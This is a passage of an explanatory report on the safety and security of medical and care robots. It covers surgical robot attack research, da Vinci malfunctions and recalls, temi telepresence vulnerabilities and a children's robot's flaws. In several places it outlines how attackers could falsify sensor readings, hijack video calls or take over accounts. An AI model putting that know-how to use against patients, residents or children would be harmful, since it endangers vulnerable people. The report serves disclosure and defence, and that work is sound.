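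A still slower attack could be mistaken for wear. During six hours of normal work with a 500-gram load, changes in the cables caused one joint's reported position to drift 0.8 degrees from its true position. Zhang and colleagues could detect slow tampering of about 0.65 mm by comparing that joint with an external sensor and with two other motors. But an attacker who understood how the readings were related could falsify both sets so that they still matched.

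False alarms were again the main obstacle. Such a monitor makes 15,850 judgements an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 16 false alarms an hour. When the researchers set a fixed limit on false alarms, they found no usable setting for detecting false joint readings, whether the error was sudden, gradual or random.

### Defences and their cost in delay

Bonaci and colleagues' main recommendation was to encrypt and authenticate all communication between the console and the robot. Staff at the two ends could agree on a secret by phone to confirm that they were connected to each other. The researchers also proposed limiting how quickly the robot carries out commands, so that a sudden burst of commands could not make it lurch, and adding a monitor that raises an alarm when a second stream of commands appears.

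They tested encryption on a separate computer between the console and the robot. It used about 3,000 kilobytes of extra memory and caused no noticeable rise in processor use. They reported that the system remained responsive but didn't give the delay in milliseconds. They worried that encrypting the video would slow it too much, so they proposed authenticating every packet as the minimum. Each prediction by the physics model took 0.011 milliseconds on a desktop computer, about 1% of the Raven II's control cycle. The safest place for the model is next to the motors, but the small processor there may be too weak, so Alemzadeh and colleagues suggested adding dedicated hardware.

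Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2025), a Japanese team, have since measured the delay that security measures add to a real telesurgery connection. In *Impact of data compression and security devices on telesurgery systems*, surgeons operated on artificial organs with the hinotori robot over a link between two hospitals 30 km apart. Security devices that monitored the traffic added between 0 and 2 milliseconds, and encryption added no measurable delay, so speed is no longer a good reason to leave such a connection unprotected.

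The test is weaker evidence of how well the devices protect a patient. The simulated attack was a port scan, which searches other machines for ways in. The devices detected the scan but missed some of the robot's own packets. Morohashi and colleagues suggest that general-purpose products may not be able to interpret the private formats that robot makers use. Such a product might then miss a harmful command in the correct format, the kind of attack that worked on the Raven II.

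Professional guidance has moved toward what the Washington team recommended. *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* tells manufacturers to assume that the network is hostile. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, an international consensus published in July 2026, calls for end-to-end encryption of both video and commands, and for alerts to both surgical teams when network conditions change. Encryption does not stop an attacker from blocking a wireless link, however, and *Toward safe clinical deployment of remote robotic surgery in Japan* lists jamming and false base stations among the remaining risks of 5G.

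### Telesurgery on patients

The Raven II experiments show what was possible on a research robot with an open network and no patient, but not that hospital robots had the same flaws. In 2015 the da Vinci, the main commercial surgical robot, used a private connection within the operating room, so an attacker would first have needed access to that connection.

Telesurgery on patients has become more common, but with protections that the Raven II lacked. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, randomly assigned 72 patients in China to remote or local robotic surgery on the prostate or kidney. The surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 km away, and the average round-trip network delay was 20 to 48 milliseconds. Remote surgery was no less reliable than local surgery, within the margin the researchers had set. The team used dedicated lines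 with a back-up and put a second console in the operating room so a local surgeon could quickly take over. The trial measured delays, lost video frames and malfunctions, but did not test how the system would respond to an attack.

Local surgeons were also ready to take over in March 2026, when a surgeon in London operated on a patient in Gibraltar, according to Fox News' *Remote robot surgery removes cancer 1,500 miles away*. In October a Florida surgeon removed the prostate of a patient 35 miles away, with another surgeon at the patient's side. UA.News' *Florida surgeon removes patient’s prostate from 35 miles away* reports that the operation was part of a study that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. The FDA has not approved the system for general use, and researchers are still assessing its cybersecurity.

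A surgeon in the room with the patient is the best protection against a blocked connection, but the places that most need telesurgery may not have a surgeon. The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* describe operations without a capable local surgeon as difficult to introduce in Japan at present, for legal, technical and ethical reasons. The US Navy is funding the Chicago research partly because it wants surgeons on land to operate by satellite on wounded sailors aboard ship.

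## Malfunctions and recalls of surgical robots

The Raven II experiments involved no patients, but malfunctions have disrupted many real operations. Most of the US evidence comes from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that may involve a device, and doctors and patients can also submit reports.

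Much of this evidence concerns the da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive Surgical. Its console has a viewer and hand controls. A cart beside the patient has four arms, which hold a camera and up to three instruments. A separate tower contains the video equipment and other electronics.

### Fourteen years of US reports

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed the MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. Software extracted details from the written descriptions, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The 10,624 reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 1,104 cases, a technical problem interrupted the procedure, and the surgical team had to restart the robot, switch to another technique or postpone the operation.

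From 2007 onwards, the rate of injury and death reports stayed fairly constant, averaging 83.4 per 100,000 operations, or about 1 in 1,200. Reports of all kinds averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 and reached about 1,000 per 100,000 in 2013. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that the robots had become less reliable. Intuitive changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery, which probably prompted more people to report problems.

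The researchers identified five main types of malfunction. Some reports fall under more than one type:

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Switches to another technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Sparks from instruments, or damage to the covers on their tips | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instruments moved, switched on or failed to respond unexpectedly | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
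| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

System errors and video problems caused most of the switches to another technique but few of the injuries. Surgical teams seem to have coped fairly well when the robot obviously stopped working. Sparks injured far more people but rarely led teams to switch techniques. This may be because a spark can burn tissue before anyone can react.

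### Why a report does not prove that the robot caused harm

A MAUDE report records only a suspicion that the device contributed to harm. A patient who dies during or after robotic surgery may have died from the disease, a known complication or a surgeon's mistake. When Alemzadeh and colleagues manually reviewed reports from before 2013, they linked about a third of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by the surgical team. Most of the death reports contained little or no information about the cause. Malfunctions were more prominent in the injury reports they reviewed, about 62% of which involved one.

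Heart, chest, head and neck surgery had 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 robotic operations, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The researchers' best explanation is that these operations are more complex and that surgeons in these fields use robots less often.

Underreporting, by contrast, lowers the figure of 1 in 1,200. The researchers treated their figures as lower bounds, and they found 160 reports that described an injury although the sender had filed them as a malfunction or "other". The true rate of harm to patients in robotic surgery may therefore be higher than 1 in 1,200, but the rate of harm caused by the robot may be lower.

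The newest figures are somewhat lower. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, with 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations, or about one injury or death per 1,700 operations. But the older study divided by the number of operations in the United States, whereas the 15.9 million operations in the newer one appear to be a worldwide total. If hospitals abroad send fewer reports to the US database, this difference may explain some or all of the apparent improvement.

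Hsieh and Huang also found that the rate of reported injuries was about 30 times as high for the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, as for the da Vinci X and Xi. Such a large gap deserves investigation, but differences in patients, surgeons' experience or reporting could account for some of it.

*Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled published clinical studies and found a more reassuring result: injuries from malfunctions occurred in 0.01% of operations, or 1 in 10,000. This measure is narrower because it leaves out injuries with other causes. Hospitals that publish their results may also have more experienced teams than those that don't.

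*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 US malpractice cases and also found that most claims concerned human error. One of the exceptions involved a gallbladder operation in which a robot arm reportedly moved by itself and the patient's liver was cut. The case, which alleged both a malfunction and improper use, was settled for $700,000.

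### A blank viewer and active instruments

Recalls often show more clearly than injury reports how a fault could reach a patient, because the maker has to identify the defect and tell hospitals what to do about it. On 30 December 2025, Intuitive began a recall of 47 consoles for its newest model, the da Vinci 5. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) reports that the displays in the consoles' viewers left the factory with outdated firmware.

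The viewer has two displays, which give the surgeon a three-dimensional picture. The surgeon would see only a flat picture if one failed and nothing if both did. In either case, the system would not raise a fault, and the instruments would stay active inside the patient. The FDA lists injury and bleeding as possible results but does not mention any patient who was hurt.

If only one display failed, Intuitive told surgeons to restart the system once it was safe to do so. Its instructions for losing both were more complicated:

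1. Remember that the robot will not stop the instruments automatically. The surgeon can stop them by taking their head out of the viewer.
2. Have someone at the bedside move the instruments to a safe space inside the patient, using an external monitor to see.
3. Restart the system to bring back the picture.
4. Press the emergency stop at any point if necessary. This locks the arms and prevents the instruments from moving.
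5. Do not begin another operation on that console until Intuitive has repaired it.

The first instruction shows a gap in the robot's normal protection. The da Vinci stops the instruments when the surgeon looks away, which assumes that a surgeon whose head is in the viewer can see. That assumption is false when both displays are blank. A surgeon who keeps looking into the viewer, waiting for the picture to return, still controls instruments they cannot see.

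An automatic stop would have helped, but someone would still have had to release any tissue the locked instruments were holding. The instructions therefore depend on an assistant who can see the external monitor and knows how to move the arms by hand.

The FDA gave the cause as "process change control", the way a company manages changes to its manufacturing. Newer firmware already existed, and Intuitive's engineers only had to visit each hospital to install it. If each console had checked at startup that its displays had the required firmware version, the factory would probably have found the error before shipping.

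### A safety test that did not report its result

An earlier recall, in November 2025, involved a test for faulty ball screws. Each da Vinci arm contains a ball screw, a threaded shaft that helps move the instrument into and out of the patient. Intuitive took action in 2022 over ball screws that had failed, then introduced the test for technicians to use at hospitals. It was supposed to detect bent or misaligned screws before they broke.

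According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), a software error prevented technicians from seeing whether an arm had passed or failed a test. Arms that had failed therefore stayed in use. The recall covered 219 units in the United States and 16 other countries. Most were older X and Xi models.

Intuitive told hospitals to stop using the affected systems immediately, a stricter instruction than the one for the blank viewers. A surgical team can see a display go dark and respond, but it has no similar way to check a screw inside an arm. The first sign of damage might be the screw breaking during an operation.

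A safeguard that fails silently can be more dangerous than having none. If technicians had known that they had no test for bent screws, they could have inspected the arms in another way or replaced suspect parts early. Having a test gave them less reason to do either. They may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that an arm was sound, when the software would not have warned them even if a screw was bent.

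A maker can fix a missing safeguard by adding one, but when an existing safeguard fails silently, the maker also needs a way to detect the failure. Intuitive could have run the test on an arm with a screw it knew was bent and checked whether the technician received a warning. It could also have required a recorded "pass" before an arm went back into service, so that a missing result would have kept the arm out of use.

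### False signals and hidden faults

Surgeons use a stapler on the da Vinci robot to close blood vessels and cut through them. In March 2026 Intuitive recalled the gray staple cartridge for its 8 mm SureForm 30 stapler. MedTech Dive reported that the robot had indicated a completed firing in cases where the line of staples was incomplete. The cut vessel could then bleed, and the team might have to switch to open surgery. The false indication may have contributed to a death.

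By late February Intuitive knew of four serious injuries and one death, according to Fierce Biotech's *Intuitive recalls surgical stapler reloads following patient death*. These reports link the faulty staple lines to bleeding but do not establish what killed the patient. The false completion message made it seem safe to continue, and without it the surgeon would have had a reason to inspect the vessel.

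Another recall involved a handheld camera that can be used with the da Vinci 5 and emits near-infrared light, which is invisible to the human eye. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci 5* (2026) describes how this light could stay on after staff tried to turn off the camera's white light. The camera would then look off, but its light source could burn a patient or staff member who touched the tip.

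The light source had indicators showing that the laser was on, but a badly placed monitor could hide them. In April 2026 Intuitive told the owners of 1,357 systems to keep the indicators in view and to hold down a button for about 2.5 seconds to switch off the light. Someone has to remember these precautions during a busy changeover from the handheld camera to the robot's own.

A mechanical fault can be easier to find. In the same month, Intuitive warned hospitals about screws on the arms of the da Vinci X and Xi, in a recall of 2,781 units. Six screws hold the mount for the cannula, the tube through which an instrument enters the body. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci X and Da Vinci Xi* (2026) states that the mount separates only if all six break. Before an operation, staff can look for a gap in the joint and try to move the joint by hand.

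The spare screws protect the patient, but they can also make it hard to tell how many have broken. An arm with five broken screws should perform normally, so the surgeon would not notice the damage from the way it moved. The inspection matters because it may reveal the damage before the last screw breaks.

### The petition about power failures

Some faults are obvious at once, but people disagree about who should prevent them. On 4 February 2026, Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon, three officers of the campaign group Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety, asked the FDA to act on power failures in the da Vinci 5. In their *Citizen Petition* (2026), they requested a recall of every da Vinci 5, a public safety warning and a warning letter to Intuitive.

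They wanted a Class I recall, the most serious kind, which applies when a product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The da Vinci recalls for blank viewers and faulty arm tests were both Class II, which applies when a product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or is unlikely to cause serious harm.

The petition followed a December 2024 letter in which Intuitive warned US customers that bad weather, tests of back-up generators and other disturbances to a hospital's electricity could repeatedly interrupt the robot or damage its circuit boards. Intuitive recommended measures outside the robot, such as unplugging parts of it daily or buying an external back-up power supply.

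A power failure can cut off the surgeon's view and control of the instruments. On the da Vinci 5, it may also affect the insufflator, which shares the tower's power supply and inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room for surgery. The space around the instruments can then collapse while the surgeon cannot see or move them. Noorchashm and colleagues estimate that a restart might take 2 to 30 minutes, but acknowledge that there is little data.

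A search of MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, found 50 potentially relevant reports on the da Vinci 5 received since the start of 2025. At least 17 of them, and possibly as many as 35, appeared to concern the power problem. The search may have missed some relevant reports because they lacked the right FDA clearance number.

During one reported operation to remove lymph nodes near large blood vessels in the chest, the robot gave a warning that it was about to shut down, the screens went black, and the arms froze. The team completed the operation after a restart. In another case, the surgeon took their foot off the pedal when the system shut down, but an instrument continued to deliver electrical energy for 2 to 3 seconds. The hospital reported no injury. A third patient had to move to another operating room and then, when a second da Vinci did not work either, to a different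 hospital.

These alarming failures don't all support the petition's explanation. An internal error appears to have caused the restart during the chest operation, and engineers replaced a faulty video component after the incident with the pedal. In another of the 15 examples, an insufflator turned itself off. Better back-up power might not have prevented any of these. The petition mentions an injured gallbladder, but its examples are better evidence of disrupted operations than of frequent serious injury.

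A month earlier, in its *Clarification Regarding December 2024 Customer Communication* (2026), Intuitive had attributed the interruptions to hospital power supplies and maintained that its letter had identified no new hazard. It had since updated the software to make the robot more robust, and had received no related complaints in more than 36,000 operations since the latest update.

That result is encouraging but does not rule out a rare problem. When an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. For 36,000 operations, that limit is about 1 in 12,000, and the true rate could be higher if some hospitals had problems but did not complain.

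The main disagreement is about how much power instability a surgical robot should tolerate. Intuitive says the da Vinci 5 works as intended with the stable supply that its instructions require. Noorchashm and colleagues argue that power fluctuations in hospitals are foreseeable and that the robot's design should protect patients from them. Their argument is stronger here, since Intuitive listed common causes of such fluctuations in its own letter. It is less clear that the danger justifies recalling every da Vinci 5, especially if the software update works.

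Neither the FDA nor Intuitive appears to have published a direct reply to the petition.

### Consoles without Secure Boot

Manufacturing errors can also leave a robot more exposed to deliberate interference. In June 2026 the British company CMR Surgical recalled two surgeon consoles in California for its Versius robot. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Versius Surgical System US* (2026), Secure Boot had mistakenly not been enabled at the factory.

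Secure Boot checks a computer's software each time the computer starts. The maker signs approved software with a secret digital key. Before running each part of the start-up software, the computer checks the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the code since the maker signed it. If the check fails, the computer refuses to run that part.

Without Secure Boot, an intruder with access to a console might be able to replace its start-up software. The altered version would then load at every restart, possibly before any program that could detect it. Secure Boot makes it harder for an intruder to keep control of the console, although it does not prevent the initial break-in. This matters because the University of Illinois attack on the Raven II began with malicious software on the control computer.

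The two consoles did not have the Secure Boot safeguard configured, but surgeons could operate normally and had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. A final factory check of the security settings could have caught the mistake. CMR or its distributor was to configure Secure Boot. The FDA described the risk as potential and did not mention an attack.

Both this error and the outdated da Vinci firmware arose during manufacturing, so a regulator could approve a sound design and still miss them. The FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots, released in September 2026, covers visualisation, software and cybersecurity, but *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as guidance on what makers should submit before selling a robot.

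### The breach at Intuitive

The only confirmed intrusion among these cases was into a company's internal business network and did not reach a robot. Intuitive (2026) disclosed in March that an attacker had got into its network through an employee's account by phishing, which uses a deceptive message or website to trick people into giving away access. The attacker obtained some customer contact and business information, along with employee and company data.

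Intuitive says the damage was limited because its business applications, factories and robots run on separate networks, and hospitals manage their own. In June the company gave its own account of an investigation and independent review, reporting that they had found no effect on its robots and no sign that anyone had misused the data.

Hospitals expect urgent emails from Intuitive about recalls, and an attacker could still use the stolen contact details to make a fake one more convincing.

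A cyberattack on a manufacturer's offices can also delay surgery without affecting any robot. In the same month, a pro-Iran group remotely wiped data from many employees' laptops and phones at Stryker, another medical device company. Fierce Biotech reported that shipping delays after the attack forced some operations to be rescheduled.

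## Elder care: the temi telepresence robot

A robot in a care home may spend much of the day alone with one resident, without the trained team that is present when a surgical robot is in use. The temi is a telepresence robot, which lets a person elsewhere see, hear, speak and move around through it. It consists of a tablet on a wheeled stand about a metre high, weighs 12 kg, and steers around obstacles using cameras, proximity sensors and a laser scanner. According to temi's *FAQ*, the company's founder, Yossi Wolf, had the idea after visiting a grandmother who was shaking so badly that she could hardly hold a cup of tea.

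McKnight's, a US trade publication, reported that the care company Maplewood Senior Living bought temis so that residents could see relatives and doctors by video. The National Robotarium's *Enhancing independent living with robotics* describes a temi that takes the lift to reach a resident who has raised an alarm. A remote care worker then takes control of the robot to assess the situation and talk to the resident.

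A temi could trip a frail person or knock them off balance, even though it cannot lift anyone and is far lighter than a loaded TUG. According to the user manual, people should stay at least 2 feet away from a temi while it is moving.

### Who may call and drive it

The first person to pair a phone with a new temi becomes its administrator. The administrator can connect at any time without anyone accepting the call (the company calls this "hopping in") and can let other people do the same. For all other callers, someone beside the robot has to accept the call on its screen.

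Once connected, a caller can drive the robot manually, send it to saved places in the building or make it patrol between them. Callers need no separate permission to drive it, so anyone who can get a call through can also move the robot.

### Four flaws in the calling system

In August 2020 the security company McAfee published four vulnerabilities that its researchers had found in a temi they had bought. The scores come from McAfee and from INCIBE's catalogue:

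| CVE number | CVSS score | Type of flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-16170 | 8.2 | Credentials built into the app | Join calls in progress |
| CVE-2020-16168 | 6.5 | Failure to verify where a request came from | Send false data and requests to the services behind the robot |
| CVE-2020-16167 | 9.1 | Missing authentication | Answer calls meant for someone else, and drive the robot |
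| CVE-2020-16169 | 9.4 | Authentication that an attacker could bypass | Gain the right to connect without anyone accepting |

Every copy of the app contained the same credential for the video-calling service. McAfee's *Call an Exorcist! My Robot’s Possessed!* explains that an outsider with this credential could join a call between two other people but could not choose whom to spy on. The software would not have notified the callers, because it was designed for only two participants. The researchers tried this on their own call and did not search for strangers' calls.

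The second flaw, recorded in INCIBE's *CVE-2020-16168* (2020), let outsiders send their own data to the services the temi relied on. Those services also failed to check which messages a user was entitled to receive, so an attacker could intercept another person's call. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-16167* (2020) confirms that answering such a call gave control of the motors. In McAfee's tests, the intruder sometimes listened unnoticed and sometimes replaced the original caller. The same flaw exposed the robot's location and the times it was online, which could reveal a household's routine.

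The fourth flaw was the most serious. A server checked whether the administrator had approved a new user, but the robot also accepted a forged approval that had not passed this check. In the TUG, too, a check elsewhere in the system did not protect the robot itself.

McAfee's researchers combined these weaknesses in a test on the company's own temi. They gave a phone the rights of an approved user and called the robot, which answered without ringing. They could then see and hear through it, drive it around and send it to its saved locations. *Robot Character Analysis Reveals Trust Issues* (McKee, 2020) notes that the only information an attacker needed about the victim was a phone number. The number of any of the robot's contacts would work, and a care home's robot might have dozens of contacts.

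McAfee reported the flaws to temi's maker on 5 March 2020, and the maker had fixed them by 15 July. McKee's team had proposed a quick remedy and a more thorough one for each flaw. The maker chose the thorough one every time, and the team confirmed that the repairs worked. NVD's *CVE-2020-16169 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists versions of the robot's software before 120 as vulnerable.

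The temi now also has a program that looks for malware. The program probably would not have detected McAfee's call, which used the robot's ordinary functions and installed nothing on it.

### An intruder who looks like a relative

Automatic answering can help residents who cannot find or press an "accept" button, or who have fallen and cannot reach the robot. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* acknowledges its appeal in emergencies but reports that specialists in technology for older people consider calls that residents cannot decline an extreme violation of privacy.

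The Canadian study *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) describes normal use of a similar robot, the Double. Five care homes had 20 of these robots, which relatives could call and drive without help from staff or any action by the resident. When one resident wanted to share a sunset with her daughter, the daughter drove the robot to the window to see it. It would have been hard for anyone passing the door to tell this from a stranger using the robot to inspect the room.

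McAfee found that the only signs of an intruder were the robot's movement and its screen, which might show little. A resident with dementia might notice the motor, the movement or an unfamiliar face on the screen. Even a healthy person can find the movement alarming. In AARP's *Living With a First-of-Its-Kind Home Robot*, the reviewer jumped at a sudden whir in the dark and turned to find the temi's screen pointing up at them. A resident with dementia might be just as frightened but forget the visit by morning, or might report a stranger in the room and have staff blame the dementia.

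Residents may also not think to end the call. In *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, Ren, Wong and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 staff about the Double. The robot's screen had an "end call" button for residents, but relatives ended every call in the study.

A night nurse is unlikely to notice an intrusion. At one of the homes, a single nurse was responsible for 50 residents at night. A robot moving at 3 a.m. would not necessarily mean that anything was wrong, because relatives could connect at any hour. One hospital patient's daughter called from Europe, where morning falls during the night in western Canada. A robot left away from its charger would not be clear evidence either, since relatives often had trouble driving it back.

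Staff who did become suspicious might not know what to do. A worker at another home guessed that 80% of her colleagues did not know how the robot worked, and a supervisor worried about weekends and evenings, when the people who usually checked it were away.

A family member might notice even less of an intrusion. In McAfee's tests, the administrator received no notice of the new contact or its increased rights. If an intruder took over a relative's call, the relative would see a dropped connection and could attribute it to the Wi-Fi problems the Canadian homes already had.

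In Ren and colleagues' study, hospital staff kept the robot at the nursing station, took it to the patient 10 minutes before a scheduled call and brought it back afterwards. This would have made an unexpected call much easier to spot, although staff hadn't designed it as a security measure. But it also prevents relatives from visiting whenever they like, and that freedom is much of the robot's value. A ringtone, the caller's name on the screen and a list of past calls that the family can check would help homes that want to keep spontaneous visits. An intruder with an approved user's rights might still appear under a familiar name, so the administrator also needs an alert whenever someone gains those rights.

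### When a robot contradicts a person's memory

A compromised or faulty robot can also do harm by giving false information. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) tested whom people would believe if a family healthcare robot contradicted their memory.

The Uppsala University researchers showed 176 people a video filmed from the point of view of a fictional user. A robot said that it was 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembered the medication being due at 5 p.m. Each participant saw one of four versions. The robot either explained its records in detail or just stated the time, and its manner was either friendly or minimal.

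When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. One would not have taken the medicine, and nine gave other answers. Wang and colleagues also asked for the most likely reason for the disagreement. The four most common answers were:

| Most likely reason | Participants | Would follow the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
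| A clock change | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| A problem with the robot | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| A change made by someone else | 35 | 12 (34%) |

Suspicion made people less likely to obey, but more than a third of those who suspected the robot or another person would still have taken the medicine at the time the robot gave. Only one of the 176 people named a security problem, a weak password, as the most likely cause.

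A detailed explanation, which mentioned an iPad and a shared family account, affected whom people blamed. Of the people who heard it, 35% thought someone else had changed the information, compared with 5% of those who did not hear it. The explanation had less effect on what they would do. Of the participants who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot that explained itself and 73% followed the one that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The robot's friendliness made no significant difference either.

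Wang and colleagues call this overtrust, but the label is only partly convincing. The video never showed which time was right, and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. The label best fits people who suspected an error and obeyed anyway. The participants were also judging a fictional person's memory, and their average age was 41. Someone who knows their memory is failing has more reason to defer to the robot and would find it harder to catch a mistake.

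Taking a medicine an hour early is often harmless, but a false reminder could lead someone to take a second dose. The temi flaws did not involve medication schedules, but other robots already give medication reminders. A British carer told The Independent that one client could go days without her medication before getting a robot, and that making fewer home visits let the carer support more people. Both are real benefits, but fewer visits also mean fewer chances for someone to notice a wrong reminder.

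Wang and colleagues recommend access controls that stop one member of a household from changing another's settings. Passwords would not be enough, because an abusive relative may have a valid one. A safer system would require a pharmacist or care worker to confirm any change to a medication schedule before it took effect.

### What care homes use in 2026

Some of the most detailed figures come from Japan, where the health ministry surveyed care providers in autumn 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Among 2,565 residential and overnight services, 47.2% had monitoring devices, 26.2% had bathing aids and 15.8% had equipment for transferring people, for example from a bed to a wheelchair. Only 2.9% had communication devices. Not all of this equipment is robotic, and the transfer category includes powered suits worn by carers. Only about 35% of the providers contacted replied, and those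 interested in technology may have been more likely to do so.

Of 2,705 providers using the monitoring devices, 36% had made regular night rounds less frequent, although only 3% had cut night staff. Sensors may detect a fall sooner than a nurse on rounds would, but a nurse who visits fewer rooms is less likely to come across a robot behaving strangely.

Elsewhere, robots mostly clean, carry things or keep people company. SoftBank Robotics America (2026) reports more than 100 floor-cleaning robots in daily use at nearly 100 US senior living communities. In a Shenzhen nursing home that Global Times visited, one humanoid robot led tai chi and a wheeled one delivered necessities and folded clothes.

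The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) describes a survey of 115 nursing home workers, who said they most needed help with moving and transferring people. In a separate survey of 104 older people, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies.

Robots that can do this work alone are still in the laboratory. In November 2026 the Chinese technology outlet APPSO reported that AIREC, a humanoid from Waseda University and its partners, had moved a dummy from a bed to a wheelchair without human help. The dummy weighed 15 kg, and its wrists and knees were loosely secured to make it easier to handle. AIREC's shoulders are not yet strong enough for people over about 50 kg. It also repeated movements learned in simulation without correcting them along the way, so it might not have adjusted if a real person had slipped or grabbed its arm.

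### Injuries from robots that lift or support people

Transferring patients is risky even without robots. *Reported Incidents Involving Non-medical Care Workers and Nursery Teachers in Hospitals* examined 95 patient incidents in a Japanese national database. About half happened while staff were helping a patient change position or transfer, and 44 of the 95 involved falls.

There appears to be no comparable public count for robots that lift, transfer or support older people, and documented injuries are hard to find. A humanoid collided with an older man in Chengdu, but it was a general-purpose machine. Researchers have found security flaws in a powered exoskeleton, but these are not evidence of injury. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* asked care staff about collisions and falls and reported no adverse events caused by the robot. But that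 robot was built to communicate, so its record provides little evidence about the danger of being lifted by a robot.

In the Japanese survey, 39% of providers with transfer equipment thought it had helped prevent accidents or near misses. But 169 of the 903 providers that had introduced it no longer used it, a much higher share than for monitoring devices. The published results do not show whether safety was a reason.

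This sparse record could mean that the machines are very safe, that few are in use, or that homes record the injuries as falls. Telling these explanations apart would require care homes to report every injury and near miss involving a robot, along with its model, its software version and whether a carer, a remote user or the robot was controlling the movement. They would also need to keep the robot's logs to distinguish an intrusion from a malfunction or a carer's mistake. To compare injury rates, they would have to count all transfers, including those done by hand or with an ordinary hoist.

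A single home could not settle the question quickly. If robots made 3,000 transfers without an injury, the rule applied earlier to the da Vinci 5 would rule out only injury rates above about 1 in 1,000. APPSO reports that a Japanese carer lifts patients about 40 times a day, so 3,000 transfers equal about 75 days of one carer's lifting. Many homes would need to pool their reports to detect rarer injuries.

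## Robots for children: unauthorised video calls and a broken finger

Some robots for children share the temi's main feature of letting relatives make video calls through them. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky examined one such robot because colleagues wanted to know whether their children's toy was safe from hackers. They published their findings in February 2024 without naming the maker or the model.

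*An educational robot security research*, the full account on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, calls the toy a "tablet on wheels". It has a large touchscreen, a camera, a microphone, learning games and a voice assistant. It has no arms and can only roll around the house, so the main danger was that someone unauthorised might talk to a child through it.

### Missing checks in an educational robot

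Parents link the robot to an app on their phone and enter the child's name and age. They can then follow the child's progress and call the robot. The maker's server decides who may do these things, and Kaspersky found that the server and the robot lacked several basic checks:

| Type of flaw | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted set-up data, in older software | Read the child's name and age on the way to the server |
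| Login that accepted a wrong password | Obtain a valid pass to the maker's services |
| Predictable robot ID, with no check on who used it | Look up the child's name, age, gender and country, and the parents' email address and phone number |
| No check that a caller had any right to the robot | Start a video call without the parent's account |
| No limit on guesses at a six-digit login code | Take over the parent's account and link the robot to another one |
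| Updates without a digital signature | Run altered software on every robot, after first breaking into the update server |

The maker's server set up a video call to a robot for anyone who had its ID, and the IDs were easy to guess. An ID is needed to identify which robot to call, but knowing it should not give anyone the right to call.

The toy rang and the child had to accept the call, whereas the temi in McAfee's test answered by itself. But a young child who is used to calls from a parent may accept any call. Kaspersky's *Smart toy vulnerabilities could let cybercriminals video-chat with kids* (2024) warns that a stranger could have lured a child out of the house or into doing something risky. The researchers showed that such a call was possible but did not report that a stranger had made one.

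The exposed location data consisted of the robot's IP address, the country and, according to Securelist, the city. A stranger could not normally find the child's home from this, but combined with the child's name and age, it could help a caller pose as a family friend.

Taking over the account would have locked the parents out, and according to Kaspersky's *Vulnerabilities in a toy robot permitting snooping. Seriously*, they would have had to ask the maker's support staff to restore their access. The attacker could then have repeated the takeover, because the robot's ID stayed the same. The six-digit code's million possible values would have been enough if the server had blocked further guesses after a few mistakes, but it did not.

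Kaspersky described the attack through software updates as theoretical. A signature like those Secure Boot checks would have let the robot reject an altered update.

Kaspersky reported the flaws on 27 March 2023. The maker acknowledged them on 24 July and had fixed them by 18 August. Kaspersky described the response as prompt, but families had a vulnerable toy for almost five months after the report. Kaspersky did not describe the individual repairs. The maker could have added most of the missing checks on its own server, without parents having to do anything, but checking signatures would also have required new software on the robots.

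Parents could cover the camera with a physical shutter, although a caller could still have heard and spoken to the child. They could also switch off the robot, which stopped both video and sound.

### Exposed conversations and altered personalities

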